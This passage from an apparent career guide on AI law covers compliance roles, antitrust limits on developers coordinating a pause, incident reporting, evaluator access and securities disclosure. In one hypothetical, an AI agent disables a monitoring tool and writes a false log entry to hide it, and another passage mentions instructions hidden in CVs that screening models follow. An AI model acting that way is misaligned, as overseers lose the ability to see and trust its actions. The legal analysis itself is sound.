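According to the IAPP survey, privacy teams lead AI governance in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams in 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. Someone looking for this job at a particular company may therefore find it in any of these departments.

Much of the work began as an extension of privacy compliance. In an earlier IAPP report, more than half of respondents were building AI governance on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Companies often add questions about AI to their existing forms. This makes sense for our bank, which needs a data protection impact assessment anyway.

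But a privacy assessment mainly covers what data a tool collects, why, and for how long. It may miss whether a CV score predicts job performance, or whether an applicant can hide an instruction in a CV that the model then follows. A lawyer who relies on the privacy form needs to add such questions and find someone technical enough to judge the answers.

Where privacy teams were in charge, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act. That is weak evidence that privacy teams do the job well, because the survey predates the Act and the figure measures how confident respondents were rather than whether their organisations complied.

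### Does a legally required officer change what companies do?

Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law requires a company to appoint an AI compliance officer. The closest precedent is the data protection officer, whose role the GDPR sets out in Articles 37 to 39:

- **Article 37** requires public bodies to appoint an officer, along with companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection.
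- **Article 38** protects the officer's independence. The company must provide resources and involve the officer early, may not give instructions on how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, and must avoid conflicts of interest. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
- **Article 39** lists the tasks, which are to advise the company, monitor its compliance, advise on impact assessments and deal with the authority.

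These articles do not give the officer the power to stop a project. A company that breaks the rules on the officer's appointment or position risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Haie, a lawyer at Steptoe. Listening to the officer's advice and then rejecting it does not break those rules.

In 2023, 25 privacy authorities investigated how data protection officers worked in practice and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, published the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The problems included too few resources, gaps in expertise, conflicts of interest, and officers who did not report directly to top management. The board still called the results encouraging, according to A&O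 Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers said they had the necessary skills, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently.

In January 2024, the campaign group noyb, which brings privacy complaints against companies, published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals. About 74% of them thought an authority would find relevant violations at an average company, and about two thirds said a fine against their own company would push it towards compliance.

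These results are compatible, because an officer can be skilled and independent while the company still breaks the law. Both surveys rely on what privacy professionals said about themselves or their industry, and neither compares companies that have an officer with similar companies that don't, so they can't show how much worse compliance would be without the role. I think the officer makes it harder for management to claim ignorance, but doesn't control what management then does.

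Under newer AI laws, Colorado's human reviewers must be able to override a decision, and the EU's overseers must have the authority to do their job. A recruiter could therefore have more legal power over one applicant's rejection than a data protection officer has over the purchase of the AI tool.

### Should compliance lawyers learn about AI safety?

Some lawyers in AI safety want to train the people who already do this work. They point out that a law achieves little until somebody inside each company turns it into procedures, and that person is often a privacy lawyer who has never studied how advanced AI systems fail. Such a lawyer may approve thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "low risk" because the approval form doesn't ask what the agents can do. Companies will then comply with the wording of the law without achieving its purpose. These lawyers also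 think that teaching experienced practitioners is quicker than turning safety-minded graduates into good compliance lawyers, and that sending every lawyer who understands AI safety into policy research leaves too few inside companies.

The main reply is that knowledge doesn't give compliance staff any power. They advise executives, who make the decisions and respond to regulators and courts that can impose real costs. The GDPR's record supports this, and suggests that the costs are often delayed. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, imposed about €4.04 billion in fines over six years but had collected only about €20 million, according to figures released in January 2026.

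Colorado may not be much stricter at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new act in 2026–27, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can also use its existing staff, but Crenshaw's letter quotes the attorney general as saying that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". A bank's lawyer who warns executives of heavy penalties in January 2027 may struggle to convince them.

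Training is still useful where the company will listen to its lawyers. A lawyer who understands how AI agents fail can ask for limits on their access to payment systems before the bank signs the contract, when changes are easy to make. Training and enforcement also work better together, because a company that fears a fine still needs someone who knows what to fix.

A lawyer in this job can prevent real harm to applicants and borrowers, but is unlikely to do much about catastrophic risk. The deployer duties in both laws are mostly about treating individuals fairly, and a bank has little influence over how a frontier developer trains or tests its models. If the most dangerous systems arrive within a few years, decisions at a handful of developers will probably matter far more than compliance at thousands of ordinary companies.

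## What do law firms do for companies that build or use AI?

Many large law firms now advertise an AI practice group. The name usually refers to lawyers from several departments who share clients and knowledge, so an associate normally joins the litigation or corporate department and takes on AI matters from there.

| Work | Which lawyers do it | What an associate does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on new statutes | Privacy and regulatory lawyers | Compares laws, drafts policies and client alerts |
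| Data and model licensing | Technology transactions and intellectual property lawyers | Drafts contract terms |
| Financing and stock market listings | Corporate and securities lawyers | Checks the company's contracts and its statements to investors |
| Investigations | White-collar and regulatory lawyers | Collects documents, prepares interviews |
| Defence | Litigators with a specialty such as copyright or antitrust | Researches motions, reviews documents, prepares witnesses |

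Companies that deploy AI most often need advice on statutes. Rebecca Engrav of Perkins Coie saw demand grow in 2025 and shift from policies on employees' use of AI to full compliance programmes, according to Law.com's *The Law Firms Benefiting the Most From the AI Boom*.

Licensing raises problems that older software contracts did not. When a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer, the developer can delete the articles once the licence ends but can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from them, so the lawyers must settle at the start whether the developer may keep selling the model after that.

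Corporate work needs the least knowledge of AI, since the securities lawyers who handle funding rounds and stock market filings would do much the same work for a drug company. Fenwick & West advised the data company Databricks on a $10 billion funding round in 2025. Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields advised Anthropic on its stock market filing, according to Law360's *Wilson Sonsini, Freshfields Advise Anthropic's IPO Filing*.

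An investigation starts when a regulator demands documents or when a company wants to know what went wrong internally. The firm's lawyers interview staff, and they begin each interview by warning the employee that they represent the company, which may later disclose what the employee says.

Getting onto an AI team depends a lot on how the firm hands out work. In some firms a coordinator assigns associates to matters, while in others associates approach partners themselves, and offering to draft a client alert on a new statute is a good way to start. A year clerking for a judge helps with litigation.

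Partners' own careers are often less direct. Andy Gass, who defends AI developers at Latham & Watkins, worked at a nonprofit that opposed copyright-like limits on scientific and medical innovation, then as a deal lawyer and an antitrust litigator, according to the Daily Journal's *Andrew Gass* (2026). Soon after joining Latham in 2010, Gass was teaching copyright at Berkeley, and so already had the relevant expertise when the first lawsuits over generative AI were filed much later.

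### How concentrated is the work?

Gass, a law firm partner, is handling about 70 federal lawsuits over training data, almost half of the total by Gass's own estimate. LawFuel reports that the clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon and Meta. Developers have good reason to share a lawyer in these cases, since most of them need to win the same argument about fair use.

The concentration is weaker across all legal work. The research company Pirical counted publicly mentioned deals and disputes for leading technology and AI companies over the ten years to November 2025. Latham had at least 252, Fenwick 223, Perkins Coie 182 and Quinn Emanuel 145. These totals include deals that have little to do with modern AI and exclude confidential advice.

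Pirical's figures are more useful for showing how much some firms depend on a single client. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for 98 of Cleary Gottlieb's 132 matters, and IBM for 82 of Jones Day's 135. The ranking changed from 2023 to 2025, when firms such as Cravath, Wilson Sonsini and Paul Weiss had the most AI-related matters. Pirical's Craig Savitzky links this change to the growth of high-stakes litigation and antitrust scrutiny.

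### Which cases can these firms not take?

The *Model Rules* usually allow a law firm to represent competitors in unrelated matters, so both OpenAI and Anthropic can use Latham against copyright owners. But if OpenAI sued Anthropic while both were clients, Latham would need consent from both to represent either one in that lawsuit.

Firms often ask clients to waive future conflicts of interest, and a large company with its own lawyers may well agree. Courts limit these waivers. In *Sheppard Mullin v. J-M Manufacturing* (2018), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an engagement agreement with a blanket waiver because the firm knew of an existing conflict and hadn't told the client.

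Under the *Model Rules*, a firm can generally argue opposite legal positions for different clients, even if one client's victory sets an unhelpful precedent for the other. For example, a firm might argue for a developer that training on films is fair use, and argue the reverse for a film studio in a case against a company the firm has never represented. The firm needs consent only if there is a significant risk that one case will materially limit the lawyer's work on the other, for instance because a win for the studio would seriously weaken the developer's case. To judge that risk, lawyers have to consider which courts will hear the cases, when, and how much the issue matters to each client.

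Commercial pressure keeps law firms from taking some cases that conflict-of-interest rules allow. An AI developer that pays a firm millions of dollars a year can take its work elsewhere if the firm argues in another case that developers should face strict liability. Partners are therefore likely to turn such cases down, including unpaid work for a safety nonprofit. An associate who wants to do that kind of work should check a firm's client list before accepting an offer.

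The ban on switching sides still applies to associates after they leave a firm, and can affect their new firm too. If a lawyer who helped defend OpenAI against authors joins the firm representing those authors, the *Model Rules* let that firm keep the case as long as it screens the lawyer from it. California doesn't allow screening if the lawyer substantially participated in the same matter.

### May competing developers agree to slow down?

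Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its safety staff want to warn other developers and propose that all of them delay similar models. The company's antitrust lawyers have to assess the warning and the proposed delay separately.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule, and that a pact to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

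Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept a safety argument about catastrophic risk, because most of the people in danger have no dealings with the developers.

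The risk depends on the design of the arrangement:

| What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They exchange safety findings | Usually moderate; higher if they also reveal prices or release plans |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Substantial, because one company's failed test holds back the others' products |
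| They sign an agreement to pause | High |
| They pause because a statute orders them to | Very low |

A pause will only hold if it has firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement exists.

Antitrust law makes lawyers nervous even about the exchange of safety findings. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes this testimony and adds that developers' employees often blame their in-house counsel for this caution when speaking off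 the record. Nobody can check those conversations, and companies that would rather not help their rivals can easily use antitrust as an excuse.

AI companies that coordinate on slowing development risk antitrust claims. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to coordinate on slowing down, and said that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The subscribers want treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents and relies on executives'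 public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company may slow down by itself. Whatever the outcome, the case gives antitrust lawyers a strong reason to read executives' essays before publication.

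### Can developers cooperate under existing law?

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued in September 2026 that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, points to existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Other writers have examined several routes in detail:

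- **Joint research ventures.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying ventures the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if they notify the government. It excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out. It could therefore cover joint testing but not a pause.
- **Advance review.** Companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" on whether it would challenge a plan. This often takes months, and a favourable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.
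- **Professional standards.** The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional bodies' rules that it would otherwise have condemned per se, according to LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*.
- **State authorisation.** Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government can permit the cooperation. Federal antitrust law generally does not reach private conduct that follows a clear state policy under active state supervision. The state would need officials who understand frontier models well enough to supervise them.

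A cautious lawyer would probably let the developer in the example warn its rivals through a written procedure that keeps prices and release dates out of the conversation. The lawyer would also tell the developer to make any decision about its own delay without consulting them.

### The debate over a waiver

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bipartisan bill in July 2026 that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt good-faith exchanges of information about listed risks, such as weapons development and loss of control over AI. It would also exempt agreements to delay the development or release of models, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. They would not need its approval, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

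The bill makes the exemption a defence that companies must prove in court. They would have to show that they acted exclusively to reduce the listed risks, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving other purposes. Plaintiffs would dispute this, because a joint delay also saves each company money and protects it from being overtaken. A developer might spend years in litigation even if it eventually won.

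Supporters argue that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. They cite cybersecurity, where the agencies published a reassuring statement in 2014 and Congress still passed an exemption the next year. Just Security's contributors developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

The leading AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Law360 reports that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

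Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the contributors and does not say how many there were, so these informed opinions can't be read as a survey of the profession.

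The case for an antitrust exemption is stronger for information sharing than for agreed delays, because telling a rival about a dangerous capability takes no product off the market. A statute specifying when developers must stop would remove most of the antitrust problem with delays, and the companies that profit from the decision would no longer make it. Even with a US waiver, companies would still be subject to European competition law.

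### What can an outside adviser change?

Outside lawyers have the most influence over what a company tests, writes down and tells the public. A lawyer who reviews a safety framework can ask for evidence behind each promise and warn that a false statement may bring a penalty. If the staff have no evidence, the company has to run the test or drop the promise. In a stock market listing, the banks usually require the law firms to state in a letter that they know of nothing misleading in the company's disclosures, and a firm that refuses to sign can delay the listing.

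Legal advice can also make a company less open. Lawyers may tell staff to put less in writing, or run an investigation through the law firm so that attorney-client privilege protects its findings from disclosure in court. Privilege can encourage people to speak honestly, but it also keeps regulators and other developers from learning what they said. It does not cover the underlying facts, such as a failed test.

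The client sets the goals. The *Model Rules* allow a lawyer to raise moral and social considerations as well as legal ones, but the company can still release the model if the release is lawful. It can also ask another firm for a second opinion. Outside lawyers often hear about a product late and answer only the question the client asked, and a junior associate may never speak to the people who make the decisions.

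Antitrust is probably the most promising specialty in these firms for a lawyer worried about catastrophic risk. Developers already say they want to cooperate on safety, and an antitrust lawyer can help them find a lawful way to do so.

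## How much can a frontier AI developer's own lawyers affect safety decisions?

A frontier developer's own lawyers usually hear about a new model earlier than an outside law firm does, and they review much of what the company tells regulators, investors and the public about the model's dangers. They can rarely stop a release by themselves. Their influence comes from narrower decisions, such as whether a release would break the company's safety framework or what an outside evaluator may publish.

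### Who works in these departments?

Anthropic's legal department is the easiest to describe because the press covered the company's preparations for a stock market listing. In August 2025 Anthropic hired Jeffrey Bleich, a former diplomat and litigator, as general counsel under Brian Israel, the chief legal officer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025). A year later Bleich became an international special envoy and Elena Leichty, an associate general counsel, took over as general counsel, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*.

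Leichty had run Anthropic's commercial legal team and, before that, spent almost six years as in-house counsel at Google. *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*, a Chinese report by 杨 that cites Bloomberg, gives these details and links the change to the listing, but we learn little about safety from it.

Anthropic has a separate head for policy work. In August 2026 it made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

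Less is public about the other two. At OpenAI, Jason Kwon was general counsel before becoming chief strategy officer, and Che Chang followed as general counsel. Google DeepMind has its own lawyers but belongs to Alphabet, where Kent Walker was in charge of both legal and policy work as of 2025. For the division of labour lower down, job advertisements are the best guide. They mostly use titles that any large technology company would use:

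| Role | Ordinary work | Where it touches safety |
|---|---|---|
| Product counsel | Reviews products before release | Checks a release against the safety framework |
| Regulatory counsel | Turns statutes into procedures | Decides what to report, and when |
| Commercial counsel | Negotiates contracts | May draft evaluators' access terms |
| Litigation counsel | Manages lawsuits and preserves evidence | Advises on what staff write down |
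| Corporate and securities counsel | Handles share sales and board papers | Checks safety claims made to investors |
| Policy staff, often lawyers | Lobby and comment on bills | Influence the rules themselves |

### Writing a safety framework and obeying it

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that exceed its revenue threshold and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect.

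The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU's code of practice, under which they give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a safety report on each model.

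These laws strengthen the product counsel's position in a release meeting. When a safety researcher argues that releasing a model would be unwise, the lawyer can add that it would be illegal, because the company promised in its framework not to do it.

But the same lawyer may also help write the framework, and has a reason to prefer promises that are easy to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Legal advice could explain that wording, but so could competition.

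The size of the penalties also limits what a lawyer can achieve with them. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for these models is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

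### When does a mishap become a reportable incident?

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

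Suppose an AI agent working inside the company switches off a monitoring tool and writes a false log entry to hide what it did, but nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, this is a critical safety incident only if it happened outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An engineer calls it a glitch, and a safety researcher calls it a serious warning. The regulatory counsel has to decide who is right, and whether the 15-day reporting period began when the engineer saw the log or when the researcher explained it.

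New York's deadline will leave much less time for that argument. In the EU, most kinds of serious incident involve actual harm, so the company might not have to report this one there.

A cautious lawyer would count the reporting deadline from the first alert and report doubtful cases. California makes this easier by exempting the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries, which may give the first hint of how developers use their discretion.

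### Choosing the words of a risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that describe the dangers of its models and its evidence about those dangers. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of the pace of progress is a threshold in the company's safety policy if AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two but described a factor above two as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

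The public sentence was true at 1.97, and Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. But SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so a lawyer who reviews such a sentence has grounds to ask for the fuller version. It is not publicly known whether any lawyer at Anthropic did so.

Outside review can also change a report's text. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update its public February report in the ways METR's revised review anticipated. METR (2026) also received an unredacted copy of an earlier report on sabotage by AI and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

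### Negotiating with outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

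METR's November assessment of Anthropic, begun in August, shows how much evidence redactions can still remove. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so the public could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

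Anthropic's reason is serious, since a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger. Redaction also protects the company's commercial secrets. A lawyer who wanted the evaluation to be useful could at least draft the contract to require the company to justify each redaction and to let the evaluator say how much is missing. SB 53 already requires similar explanations when a developer redacts its own safety documents.

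OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fall short of the promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

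Each group works within an agreed scope. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the deal.

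That right mattered within three weeks. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the contract. But the clause on scope probably deserves more of a lawyer's attention than the clause on redactions, because it limits what evaluators can examine and therefore what they can publish.

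Google's arrangements are less well documented, but it took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had more access and editorial independence for this report than in earlier evaluations.

### The White House deadlines

The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, also include outside review. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

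The companies' lawyers have less than four weeks to work out what counts as an auditor and how independent one must be. They also have to decide where the safety team sits within the company and whether it reports to the board or to the executives whose products it reviews. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord.

No agency can fine a company merely for missing a voluntary deadline. But if the company falsely claims to have met it, regulators can sue over deceptive statements to consumers, and investors can sue over statements that misled them.

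### Why are safety claims risky under securities law?

A company that sells shares to the US public files a registration statement, which includes a list of "risk factors". Investors can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them, and they don't have to prove that the company was careless. The company's directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

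Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Section 11 damages can approach the full price of the shares in an extreme case, so a misleading sentence about safety could cost far more under Section 11 than under SB 53.

The filing's text on AI-accelerated research changed twice in 15 days:

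- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.
- **10 November.** It said it had met the threshold, based on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

The November 2 correction fits a rule that securities lawyers in California know well. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. The careful wording of November 10 also has a legal use, because under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. The statutory protection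 for companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

A day before the last amendment, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic therefore disclosed an important safety fact in paperwork for investors before it did so through its own safety channels.

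Securities law does not always make companies candid. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the original filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. Once a company is listed, its lawyers may also see silence as safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can.

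### What can a lawyer do when executives ignore a danger?

Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards work. The safeguards fail a test, and the chief executive orders the release anyway.

Under Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer who knows that an executive is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must act in the company's best interests. Normally that means reporting the problem to a higher authority in the company, and to the board if necessary. The rule applies here because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. If the framework had allowed the release, the lawyer could still object, but would have no duty to take the objection to the board.

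The outcome then depends on the board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, a safety committee can halt a release, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025.

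If the board does nothing, the lawyer may resign, and in a few situations may tell someone outside:

| Rule | When the lawyer may speak |
|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.13 | The board fails to deal with a clear violation of law that is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially |
| Model Rule 1.6 | To prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, or serious financial harm from a client's crime or fraud that used the lawyer's services |
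| California's rules | To prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm |
| SEC Part 205 | To prevent or repair a material violation likely to cause investors or the company substantial financial injury |

The main obstacle for a lawyer in San Francisco is that California's rules let them report up to the board but, unlike Model Rule 1.13, don't permit them to report outside the company. A breach of SB 53 leads to a civil penalty and is not in itself a crime, so the lawyer would probably have to keep quiet about the release unless it broke some criminal law.

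Part 205, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules for lawyers who advise companies on securities law, offers a possible way around this. The rules apply once a company files a registration statement. A lawyer who sees credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the chief legal officer and, if the response is inadequate, to the audit committee or the board. The lawyer may then go to the SEC without the company's consent.

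In the example, Part 205 could apply if the company had told investors that it follows its safety framework. It probably would not cover a product counsel who gives no securities advice. The SEC says that lawyers who comply with its rule in good faith cannot be disciplined under stricter state rules. California lawyers have disputed this, and few lawyers would want to be the first to test it in court.

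### Have legal staff made developers more cautious?

Only a few cases are public, and most are ambiguous. The journalist Keach Hagey reported one from OpenAI in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by the company's safety board. When Murati checked with Kwon, a company lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that impression. On this account, Kwon's honest answer removed an excuse for skipping the review. The episode also suggests that staff would have accepted a lawyer's word as a reason to skip it.

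Anthropic's lawyers have defended the company's safety limits in court. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government banned its products in response. Anthropic sued and won an order suspending the ban, 杨 reports. But executives had chosen the limits, and the lawyers made them easier to keep.

Lawyers can also make a developer less open about risks. Reuters obtained an internal email by Nicholas Carlini, then a Google researcher, about a 2020 paper showing that language models can leak their training data. Carlini wrote that the company's lawyers required softer wording, such as "risks" instead of "dangers", and the removal of references to Google's own technology. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) reports that, until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get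 departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

None of these cases shows a company lawyer stopping a dangerous release. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because confidentiality hides both successes and failures. A lawyer cannot tell anyone outside the company that they persuaded a team to delay a model by a month or to leave a warning out of a report.

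## How do lawyers litigate copyright and chatbot harm cases?

Most private AI lawsuits in the United States concern either works that developers copied to train their models or injuries that people blame on chatbots. The copyright cases are further along, and have produced rulings on the main defence, an appeals court decision and a $1.5 billion settlement. The best-known chatbot case, over the death of a 14-year-old, ended in a private settlement before anyone had proved the product defective.

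### What does a copyright owner have to prove?

The owner must show that they hold a valid copyright and that the defendant copied the work. For a US work, the owner must register it with the Copyright Office before suing. Early registration also gives access to statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Statutory damages matter because an author might struggle to prove that the inclusion of one book among millions in a training set cost them even $50.

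Developers rarely deny copying, since they have to copy a text to train on it. They argue fair use instead, and the judge weighs four factors:

| Factor | Typical argument for the owner | Typical argument for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | It is commercial and competes with the original | It is "transformative", because the model learns patterns and writes new text |
| Nature of the work | Novels and songs are creative, so the law protects them strongly | The work is factual, or already published |
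| Amount copied | All of it | Training needs whole works, and users see little or none of them |
| Effect on the market | Lost sales and lost licence fees | The model's output doesn't replace any particular book |

The first and last factors usually decide the case, and they are where judges have disagreed about AI.

### The rulings on fair use

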